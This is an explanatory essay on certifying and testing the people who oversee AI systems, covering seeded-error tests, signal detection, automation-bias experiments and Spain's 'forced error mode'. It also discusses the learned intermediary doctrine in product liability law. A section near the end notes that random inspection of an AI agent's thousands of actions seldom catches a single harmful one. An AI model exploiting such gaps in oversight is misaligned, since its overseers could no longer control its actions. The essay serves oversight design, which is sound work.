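Somebody must also decide which category an update belongs to. The provider knows most about it, but has a commercial reason to call it minor. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on the provider's judgement. The FAA let pilots of earlier 737s switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training, and their manuals did not describe new software that could push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for the training requirements. A hospital should therefore see the comparison of the two versions for itself, and be able to delay an update until its overseers are ready.

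### Should overseers need a licence?

The main argument for licensing is that the organisation choosing the overseer saves money by choosing carelessly, and patients cannot check its choice. With a licence, someone outside the organisation would judge the overseer's competence before anything went wrong. A licence would also help overseers refuse unsuitable work. A reactor operator who has missed too many shifts may not return to the controls without supervised hours, even if the employer objects. Radiologists have no similar protection if they feel unready for new software, and can only ask to be excused.

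Testing costs money and takes staff away from patients. Letting employers run the tests under outside supervision can limit the cost. The NRC, for example, lets power plants write and grade licensing exams that it has approved. Hospitals could also share test scans. The expense would be easier to justify for a bleed detector than for software that drafts appointment letters.

A shortage of qualified people could be more serious. If a hospital had no licensed overseer for the night shift, it might have to switch off software that catches bleeds its radiologists miss. Strictly enforcing England's 5,000-case minimum would have excluded more than four in ten of the readers in the 2021 study. Nobody has experience with a new system at first, so aviation regulators can relax the 100-hour rule when an airline introduces an aircraft type it has not used before.

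England also dealt with a shortage by training more kinds of people. According to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016), helping radiographers, who traditionally take the images, move into more senior roles gave the programme the capacity to have two people read every mammogram and to raise the upper age limit for screening from 64 to 70. In the 2021 study, advanced practitioner radiographers did not differ significantly from radiologists in how often they found cancer or called women back. Consultant radiographers, who are more senior, called women back somewhat more often, though the researchers could not adjust for experience.

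Licensing may protect incumbents, because established professionals often help to write the entry requirements and can make them harder than the work demands. Critics often cite the rule that airline first officers need 1,500 flight hours. Congress required it after a 2009 airline crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people, although both pilots had more than 1,500 hours. Angle of Attack's *Aeronautical Experience* lists 500 hours of cross-country flying and 100 at night among the requirements, but a pilot can accumulate the hours without flying an airliner. The best protection against such barriers is to license anyone who can pass a realistic test, whatever their job title.

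The hardest objection to answer is that a regulator could take years to write an examination for a product that changes every few months. CEN's draft for ethicists describes its competences as durable, meaning they should stay valid as the technology changes. That is plausible for understanding automation bias or error rates, but not for knowing which bleeds this year's software misses. A licence could cover the lasting knowledge, and the hospital could test the rest and keep records for inspectors.

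A single licence for all AI overseers would make little sense, because reading a head scan has almost nothing in common with reviewing a loan decision. It would be better to add an endorsement for a specific system to an existing professional licence, like a pilot's type rating, and to require it only where a missed error could cause serious injury. In occupations that don't require a licence, the deployer could authorise its own overseers, provided an outside body regularly checked how it tested them.

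## How to test whether an overseer catches errors

A useful test has to measure both how many of a system's errors an overseer catches and how many of its correct outputs the overseer wrongly overrides. An overseer could get a perfect score on the first measure by rejecting every output, or on the second by approving every output.

### Two overseers compared

Suppose a hospital's software processes 10,000 head scans a month and gets 2% of them wrong, producing 200 errors and 9,800 correct results. Overseer A catches 90% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct results. Overseer B catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct results. The table compares both overseers with someone who approves everything.

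| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Correct results wrongly overridden | 490 | 98 | 0 |
| Final results that are right | 94.9% | 98.2% | 98.0% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because it gives a needless second scan the same weight as a missed bleed. A ranks worst of the three on that measure, and B scores barely better than an overseer who approves everything.

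A catches 60 more errors than B but makes 392 more wrong overrides, so A is better only if a missed error does more than about 6.5 times as much harm as a wrong override (392 divided by 60). Below that ratio B is better, unless a missed error does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a wrong override. In that case, the hospital would do best to let nobody override the software.

For the night radiologist, the true ratio is probably well above 6.5, even though some missed bleeds would clear up harmlessly. In other jobs, the ratio is less obvious. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), contrasts a missed breast cancer with a bank's false fraud alert, which mainly annoys a customer. It suggests that overseers could learn in training which kind of mistake to watch for.

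A legal standard that required only a high catch rate would favour A, and one that required only high accuracy would favour B. The standard therefore has to state the trade-off, either by saying how many wrong overrides are as bad as one missed error or by setting two limits, such as catching at least 85% of errors while overriding at most 5% of correct results. A medical society or a regulator would be better placed to choose the limits than hospitals alone, because hospitals pay for the extra scans while patients suffer most of the harm from missed bleeds.

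### Skill and willingness to object

One overseer might catch fewer errors than another because they are worse at recognising errors or because they are more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

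The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the overseer, on average more for wrong outputs than for correct ones. The overseer objects when the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means that the overseer needs more suspicion before objecting. If H is the share of errors caught and F is the share of correct outputs overridden, then

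d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For A, d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. For B, d′ is 2.58 and c is 1.04. A is somewhat better at telling errors from correct results, but B's reluctance to object makes more difference. If B were willing to override 5% of correct results, as A does, B would catch about 83% of the errors instead of 60%. Reluctance therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between them.

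The hospital may only need to tell B clearly that missed bleeds matter more than extra scans, or assure B that nobody will get into trouble over a false alarm. But someone with a low d′ needs training or a different job. Alternatively, the display may need to change, since Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the relevant cues are available to overseers and whether overseers can detect them.

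Testing only accuracy can miss differences in how much evidence overseers require before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes that two people can perform equally well with AI support despite such differences.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. With an error rate of 2%, A's threshold would be best if a missed error were about 29 times as bad as a wrong override, and B's if it were about 3.4 times as bad. The system's quality also matters. In a model of people who take advice from AI, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that a neutral threshold works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that people should lean towards accepting the advice when the AI is more accurate. A limit on wrong overrides that suits this year's bleed detector may therefore be too high if next year's is more accurate.

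### How many errors a test needs

Aerospace companies have a similar problem testing inspectors who look for cracks in hardware. *Data Points*, a column from the standards organisation ASTM, explains one common test. An inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 has shown, with 95% confidence, a true detection rate of at least 90%, because someone whose true rate was exactly 90% would find all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). A test that allows one miss needs 46 cracks.

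The same calculation works for an overseer and seeded errors. The table shows what a perfect score proves.

| Seeded errors, all caught | 5 | 10 | 20 | 29 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible catch rate, at 95% confidence | 55% | 74% | 86% | 90% | 95% |

Five test scans at the end of a training course show very little about how well a radiologist catches errors, because one who gets all five right could still miss more than four errors in ten.

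ASTM also describes giving inspectors who miss one of the 29 cracks another 17, and passing them if they find all of those. This second chance raises the probability that someone with a true detection rate of 90% will pass from under 5% to about 7%. An examiner who wants 95% confidence should decide in advance whether to use 29 errors with no misses allowed or 46 with one miss allowed.

Even so, many good overseers would fail both versions. An overseer who catches 95% of errors would pass the 29-error test only 23% of the time and the 46-error test 32% of the time. The residents in Geneva found 47 of the 53 bleeds that the software missed, or 89%, so most of them would probably fail. An easier test could use 50 seeded errors and allow up to five misses. Passing it would show a true catch rate above 80%, again with 95% confidence, and the overseer who catches 95% would pass about 96% of the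 time. To require a 90% rate, regulators would have to use much longer tests or turn away many competent people.

These figures assume that every seeded error is equally hard to catch. ASTM warns that inspectors find large cracks more easily than small ones, so the 29 cracks must be of the same type and size. A radiologist who caught 29 assorted bleeds, many of them large, might still be poor at finding three-millimetre subdural bleeds.

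An overseer can also get a good total score and still miss dangerous errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites data from one medical school in which many students with high overall marks missed actions essential to patient safety. Some licensing exams fail anyone who makes certain critical errors. A test for radiologists on the night shift could likewise include a separate section on thin subdural bleeds that they have to pass.

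Testing everybody on everything would be expensive. NASA reduces the cost by publishing standard flaw sizes, each meant to be the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors might miss with a given method. Inspectors don't have to prove individually that they can find flaws of that size. A radiology society could publish a similar list of the software errors that most qualified radiologists catch. Hospitals would then need to test staff individually only if they relied on them to catch harder errors.

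Testing whether an overseer stays within the limit on wrong overrides requires a separate sample of correct outputs. If the overseer overrides none of them, it takes 59 outputs to show with 95% confidence that the wrong-override rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Ordinary work supplies plenty of correct outputs, provided somebody later establishes which outputs were correct.

### Planting errors instead of waiting for them

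Overseers encounter real errors too slowly to be tested on them. If 30 radiologists share the 10,000 scans equally, each will need more than four months to see 29 errors, and longer if the software improves.

Testing overseers on real errors also inflates their scores, because errors that everyone misses aren't counted. The Stockholm researchers found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed, but only because they rechecked the images. With seeded errors, the examiner knows the answers beforehand and can give every candidate equally difficult scans.

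Airports test baggage screeners through threat image projection. Software inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught the item. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the technique for keeping AI overseers vigilant.

A test that doesn't resemble the real job can be badly misleading. If half the outputs in an exam are wrong, candidates soon notice and become more willing to object, so they will probably catch more errors than on an ordinary shift. But an exam with a realistic error rate of 2% would need 1,450 scans to include 29 errors. Spreading the seeded scans over normal work makes more sense. At one for every 100 real scans, each of the 30 radiologists would read about 40 a year, which would take a little over three hours at five minutes per scan.

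The test also has to match the workload and controls of the real job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If radiologists must type a justification for every override at work but only click a button in the test, the test will overestimate how often they override the AI.

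Planting errors in live work carries risks, however. A doctor might order treatment for a patient who does not exist, and a real patient has to wait while the radiologist reads a planted scan. A hospital would have to keep planted scans out of medical records and reveal each one as soon as the radiologist signs the report.

### Checklists and Spain's forced error mode

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes checklists and empirical testing as two extremes of how thoroughly a regulator could check human oversight. An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button or that somebody has told the overseers about automation bias. This costs little, but a deployer could tick every box while its overseers miss most errors. In empirical testing, researchers watch overseers at work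 and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This provides real evidence of how well overseers perform, but it is expensive and requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not apply in other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests as software and staff change.

Bauer (2026) makes a related complaint about the AI Act in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Outsiders can see that a deployer assigned and trained an overseer, but this is poor evidence that the overseer can overturn a wrong output.

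Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so it would be safer to divide the work by subject. Auditors can inspect the stop button, the rota and the override rules, but only a test can show whether the radiologist catches bleeds. Testing with seeded scans also costs much less than a research study, because a hospital only needs to know how its own staff perform with its own software.

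Some errors are hard to plant in a test because people disagree on the right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. An examiner could still plant clear cases, such as two job applications that are identical except for the applicants' names but have different scores.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has come closest to recommending a test of this kind. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 proposes that providers build in a "forced error mode", which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that deployers can see whether overseers notice. Deployers would use it before putting the system into service and again as training. In one example, a system that controls an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor must spot the problem, mark the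 dose as wrong and enter the right one. In another example, an official must notice that a proposed welfare payment does not fit the family's income and needs.

AESIA restricts planted errors to test environments, because a planted error in a live system could cause a real one. That is sensible for an insulin pump, although people who know they are being tested will probably do better than usual. For head scans, a hospital might reasonably use both methods, giving radiologists an exam before they start work and occasionally planting errors afterwards.

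The guide also recommends assessing what people learned from their training, rather than just recording attendance. For the insulin pump, it describes continuous evaluation, particularly of new versions. But AESIA does not specify how many errors to plant or how many an overseer must catch. Both of its examples use only wrong outputs, so a doctor who rejected every dose would catch every error. The forced error mode would be a proper competence test if it also included correct outputs and set separate pass marks for rejecting wrong outputs and accepting correct ones.

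### What experiments on professionals have found

In some experiments, wrong advice from AI has greatly reduced professionals' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

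| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The drop in accuracy partly reflects how much correct suggestions help, since these figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The suggestions' 30% error rate is also far higher than a hospital would normally accept.

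General training in AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and after adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

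The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. The drop on the three affected cases was probably larger than the average drop. Practice with real failures may work better than general instruction. The EDPS cites research in which exposing people to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias, although Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training as inconsistent.

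Specific warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, half of the participants saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case, supplied by three other language models. With errors again in three of six cases, these doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only ChatGPT's recommendations, though the confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. If the three rating models all make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor will see a green light next to a wrong answer. Because the warning changes the doctor's score, a competence test has to use the same display that doctors use on the ward.

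Explanations have a weaker record. Peh and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations from an AI. In signal detection terms, the explanations moved the threshold without improving discrimination. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The EDPS does cite work in which simple explanations reduced over-reliance on difficult tasks, but a provider should not assume that an explanation makes the overseer more competent.

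Other experiments have found much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, it occurred about 7% of the time, and AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, which is another reason to measure how often overseers override correct advice.

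At the other extreme, participants in a small study, most of them from nursing, accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations, even though they trusted these less than the correct ones (*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*). A questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor substitute for testing whether overseers catch errors.

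The figures vary partly because researchers count different things. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This is a share of errors, so it is not comparable to the pathologists' 7%. A regulator would have to decide what to count before taking a pass mark from this research. The experiments suggest that a certificate or years of experience cannot replace a measured score on the actual task.

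An employer's priorities can also affect an overseer's score, whatever the overseer's skill. EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from a biased AI system and others from a fairer one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests first. Training them to recognise bias might change little if the employer rewards something else.

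### Testing people who supervise AI agents

A radiologist can look at every scan, but an AI agent carrying out a long task may take thousands of actions, far more than anyone could check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them harmful, and the overseer inspects 50 at random. The chance that the harmful action is among them is 5%. An overseer who recognises 90% of the harmful actions they inspect would therefore catch it 4.5% of the time, and one who recognises all of them would catch it 5% of the time. This overseer would gain far more from choosing better which actions to inspect than from getting better at recognising harmful ones.

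Peh and colleagues cite a recent review that found no validated test of an individual's full set of skills for controlling AI agents, including setting the agents' permissions, recovering from errors and independently checking the agents' work.

An examiner could still test several of these skills one at a time. Before the agent starts, the examiner could show the overseer a list of proposed permissions that includes a dangerous and unnecessary one, such as letting an agent that books scans delete patient records. During a simulated run, the examiner could stage a fault and time how long the overseer takes to stop the agent. Afterwards, the examiner could give the overseer the log of a finished run with one harmful action planted in it, and as much time to find it as they would have at work. Some logs should contain no harmful actions, to measure how often the overseer raises a false alarm.

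The sample sizes are hard to manage when overseers have to judge whole runs. If each log takes an hour to review, 29 flawed runs and 29 clean ones would take each overseer 58 hours. It may be more practical to test the deployer's whole arrangement once, including its automated monitors and its rules for choosing which actions to inspect. The EDPS recommends inspecting more actions where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also notes that this kind of review often finds harm only after it has happened.

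A more basic limit is that examiners can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of and know how to recognise. A bleed missed on a scan usually comes to light eventually, when the patient gets worse or has another scan, but after an AI agent finishes a long and complicated task, there may be nobody who can tell whether it did the task properly. A good score would then be evidence that an overseer can catch familiar kinds of error, but little evidence that they can catch new ones.

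A deployer can reduce the problem by limiting what the agent may do without permission. If only ten of the 1,000 actions could cause lasting damage, such as deleting a record or sending a prescription, the deployer can require a person's approval before each one. That person can check ten actions individually, and an examiner can use seeded errors to test how well they do it, as with the radiologist.

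## How a warning to a doctor can discharge a manufacturer's duty

After an accident in a hospital, an AI supplier may argue that it warned the staff of the danger and that the rest was their responsibility. Makers of drugs and medical devices have used that argument in American courts for decades, often successfully. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the clinicians who treat them. Every state now has some version of the doctrine, according to Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*, a survey written to help lawyers who defend manufacturers.

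### An arthritis drug and a polio vaccine

The name comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeals decision that lawyers usually date to 1966. Maxine Cornish took chloroquine, a drug widely used for arthritis, daily for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. A medical journal first described this side effect in October 1959, almost a year after she started. In 1960, Sterling Drug added it to the product cards its sales representatives gave doctors, but the jury heard evidence that doctors did not regularly consult them. The company did not write to all doctors until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

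Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about harm to a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted this argument for products sold over the counter, partly because a label cannot help buyers who do not know they are sensitive. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that prescription drugs are different because a doctor stands between the manufacturer and the patient as a "learned intermediary". A doctor who knows the symptoms can watch for them and has a good chance of preventing injury when the damage develops slowly. The court upheld an $80,000 award to Cornish, although the phrase it introduced now mostly protects manufacturers.

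Judge Wisdom, in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), gave the classic justification for the doctrine. Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, and a doctor can weigh a drug's benefits and dangers for a particular patient. The manufacturer never meets the patient, so it ordinarily has to warn only the prescribing doctor.

Wyeth still lost, because no doctor had weighed the vaccine's risks for the patient. In May 1970, a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave the company's polio vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes. About two weeks later she developed polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. The nurse had read the leaflet in the package, but the clinic's nurses did not pass its warnings on to parents. Wyeth said it had not known that the clinic would give the vaccine without a doctor's involvement, but one of its expert witnesses testified that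 the industry knew most people received the vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics. The court held that Wyeth should have warned the parents or made sure the health department did.

### From a known risk to an independent decision

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) sets out the modern rule in section 6(d). A manufacturer must give clinicians "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm" reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks. If the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that clinicians will not be in that position, it must warn the patient.

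The doctrine concerns risks that the manufacturer has a duty to disclose. As Justice Groban explained in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), a California Supreme Court decision, these exclude risks that are speculative or negligible and those that doctors already know about. In a strict liability claim, where the patient does not have to prove carelessness, the duty also covers risks that the manufacturer did not know about but could have discovered from the best science of the time.

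The warning must also be adequate. The Southern District of Ohio's *Williams v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) quotes an Ohio Supreme Court test that requires a warning to be forceful in proportion to the risk. A warning can fail that test if it came too late, sounded reluctant or lacked urgency. A line on a product card might therefore not be enough for a drug that can destroy part of a patient's sight.

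The warning then has to reach a clinician who knows the patient and will decide independently whether to use the product. The nurse in *Reyes* had the warning but made no such decision. Ordinarily, the doctor judges whether the benefits justify the risks for this patient and tells the patient enough to make an informed choice.

Once a manufacturer has adequately warned the doctor, the responsibility is the doctor's. If the doctor disregards the warning or never mentions it to the patient, the patient can sue the doctor but generally not the manufacturer. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) note in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that courts enforce the doctor's duty through the law on malpractice and informed consent, not product liability.

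### Bad designs and careless doctors

The doctrine is a defense only to claims about warnings, so a manufacturer that fully warns every doctor can still be liable for a defective design. Section 6(c) of the Restatement makes a defective design hard to prove. A patient has to show that the risks are so great, compared with the benefits, that reasonable clinicians who knew about both would not prescribe the product to any class of patients. A drug that is dangerous for most people but worth prescribing to one small group would not be defective under this test. Nebraska's Supreme Court refused to adopt the test in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000).

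The doctrine does not excuse a negligent doctor either. If anything, an adequate warning strengthens the patient's claim against the doctor, because it shows what the doctor should have known.

A manufacturer that gave no proper warning cannot easily avoid liability by blaming a careless doctor. Sterling complained that Cornish's doctors had not kept up with the medical literature. The Eighth Circuit replied that a manufacturer that negligently fails to warn is liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done". Later courts have been less categorical, mainly because they look more closely at causation.

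### Would a better warning have changed anything?

A patient who proves that a warning was inadequate must also prove that the inadequate warning caused the injury. Most courts ask only whether a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision, according to Pharmaceutical Online (2024), a trade publication. In *Salinero v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), for example, a federal appeals court applying Florida law required the patient to show that her doctor would not have used the device with a better warning.

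The court in *Himes* took a different approach. Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy, the treatment at issue in *Bolam*, 26 times for severe depression after at least nine drugs had failed. She alleged that the device's maker had not warned her doctor that it could cause permanent brain damage and severe memory loss. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known. Under the usual rule, that testimony would have ended her claim.

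California's Supreme Court gave her another way to prove causation. She could show that her doctor would have passed a stronger warning on to her, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the doctor's advice. Groban reasoned that doctors recommend treatments but patients decide whether to have them. The test is objective because injured patients may sincerely but wrongly believe they would have refused. He accepted that few prudent patients would refuse a last-resort treatment that their doctor thought necessary to save their life.

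The court did not decide what happens if the doctor would never have read the stronger warning. The manufacturer's lawyer argued that Himes's doctor had read none of the material it sent him and that this broke the chain of causation. If courts accept that argument, a manufacturer with a poor warning will be better off when its intermediaries are careless. That would be odd for a doctrine that relies on their diligence, but it is also hard to say that a missing sentence harmed a patient if nobody would have read it.

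It is too early to know how broadly courts will apply *Himes*. Steven Boranian, writing on a blog for defence lawyers, thinks it changes only the law on causation and complains that patients' lawyers are already trying to stretch it.

### Vaccination, advertising and West Virginia

The exception for mass vaccination comes from *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), which the court followed in *Reyes*. It exists because nobody makes an individual medical judgement, so it does not necessarily apply just because someone other than a doctor gives the vaccine. Other courts have treated registered nurses as learned intermediaries, as Montana's Supreme Court noted in *Stevens v. Novartis* (2010). Some courts have also recognised an exception for contraceptives. FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* explains that the doctor arguably has a smaller part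 in choosing them.

Advertising has been more controversial. *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999) concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin and that Wyeth had advertised directly to women. The trial court dismissed the claims because a doctor still has to decide whether a drug is suitable, even if an advertisement prompted the patient to ask for it. The New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed and held that the doctrine does not protect a manufacturer that markets a drug directly to patients. It limited the effect on manufacturers by presuming that warnings are adequate if they comply with the FDA's requirements.

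By June 2022, no other state had followed New Jersey in creating an advertising exception, as the defence lawyer Michelle Yeary (2022) pointed out. That month, in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly* (2022), the Washington Supreme Court unanimously refused to create one in the case of a man who had a stroke after taking Cialis. The court thought the reasons for the doctrine still held when a manufacturer advertises, because the patient cannot get the drug without a doctor.

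In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court considered a less typical kind of marketing, a manufacturer's video shown at a clinic. Patricia Hamilton took Remicade for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and developed lupus-like symptoms. The video, which she had watched at the clinic where she received the drug, did not mention this side effect. A lower court created an advertising exception to the rule that warning the doctor is enough, but the Supreme Court reversed. Her doctors had prescribed the drug before she saw the video and already knew about the risk, and there was no evidence that a different warning would have changed what she or her doctors did. The court left open whether an exception might apply to a manufacturer that deliberately misleads patients.

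West Virginia's highest court went further than New Jersey's and rejected the whole doctrine in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), after a woman died within days of starting a heartburn drug. The judges thought that patients no longer relied entirely on their doctors, because of advertising and changes in medical practice. They reasoned that a company that profits from advertising to patients can reasonably warn them too. The legislature reversed the ruling in 2016 with a statute that lets manufacturers rely on adequate warnings to clinicians.

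The critics have a point about advertising, since a company that advertises a drug's benefits to patients on television can presumably mention its risks too. But a general warning cannot replace advice from someone who knows the patient's other illnesses and medicines. Requiring both would address the critics' concern and keep the doctor involved in the decision.

### The surgical robot and the hospital

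In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, the manufacturer had warned the surgeon, and the parties disputed whether it also had to warn the hospital. In September 2008, Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington state. Bildsten had performed the open operation 80 to 100 times over 15 years, but this was his first robotic operation without supervision.

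The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, advised surgeons to start with simple cases. Taylor's was not simple, and the operation went against three specific warnings:

- Patients should have a body mass index below 30. Taylor's was 39.
- They should have had no previous surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor had had three such operations.
- They should lie tilted steeply, head down. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not position him that way.

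During the operation, Bildsten discovered a tear in Taylor's rectum and had to switch to open surgery. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later. His widow continued the lawsuit he had started. The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled before trial, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten.

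In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court threw out that verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Justice Owens relied first on the state's product liability statute, which requires adequate warnings "with the product". The hospital had bought the robot, so the warnings had to go there.

Her second reason was that the hospital decides who may use the robot. State law already made hospitals responsible for the competence of their medical staff, and Intuitive's lawyer had accepted that Harrison had to judge whether Bildsten could operate unsupervised. Harrison gave surgeons permission after two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons do not become confident with the robot until they have done 150 to 250 procedures. A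 hospital cannot sensibly decide how much practice to require if it does not know the device's dangers.

The learned intermediary doctrine did not excuse Intuitive from warning the hospital, because the doctor is an intermediary only between the manufacturer and the patient. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual even if every pilot has a copy.

The court ordered a new trial but did not hold Intuitive liable. It also approved an instruction allowing the jury to treat Bildsten's negligence as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the manufacturer of responsibility. Intuitive could therefore argue that no company would have expected a surgeon to ignore such specific advice.

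In dissent, Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but thought that only the hospital could sue over a breach of that duty. She added that Taylor's widow had already settled her claim about how the hospital chose its surgeons. Business groups and defence lawyers criticised the decision more harshly. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017) objected that the majority had not explained how a warning to the hospital could realistically have helped Taylor. Yeary (2017) called the decision bizarre and without precedent, and *Expanding Duties, Eroding Protections*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster, predicted that few other states would follow it.

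The foundation's objection is the most serious, because Bildsten already knew what the warnings said. But the hospital, Harrison, could have used them to set a rule that new robotic surgeons could operate alone only on patients who met the manufacturer's criteria, which would have excluded Taylor. His widow would still have had to prove that Harrison would have adopted such a rule, and it might not have, since it was content with two supervised operations.

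### Intermediaries who know as much as the maker

The Supreme Court of Canada demands more of manufacturers. In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), it accepted the learned intermediary rule in principle, but held that a manufacturer can use it only if the intermediary's knowledge of the risks approximates its own. The case concerned a woman whose breast implant had ruptured. Dow Corning had received reports of unexplained ruptures, but its warnings to surgeons at the time did not explain that an implant could rupture during ordinary activity. Because Dow Corning had not told her surgeon what it knew, it could not rely on the rule.

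That condition is useful because it focuses on what the manufacturer has not disclosed. A warning that implants sometimes rupture may be true, but it leaves the surgeon knowing much less than a company with a file of complaints. Surgeons need to know about the dangers in enough detail to advise a patient, but the condition does not require them to understand how to manufacture silicone.

*Hollis* also makes causation easier for patients to prove than *Himes* does. The patient does not have to prove that the surgeon would have passed on a better warning, so a manufacturer that withheld information cannot benefit from speculation about what a careless surgeon would have done with it. The Canadian court also asked what this particular patient would have decided, whereas the California test is what a prudent person in the same position would have decided.

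Outside medicine, suppliers of industrial materials often rely on the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, which covers sales to knowledgeable buyers who can pass on warnings. California's Supreme Court set out its version in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). William Webb had handled asbestos-cement pipes at work and developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Special Electric had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, which made such pipes, and argued that such an experienced company did not need a warning.

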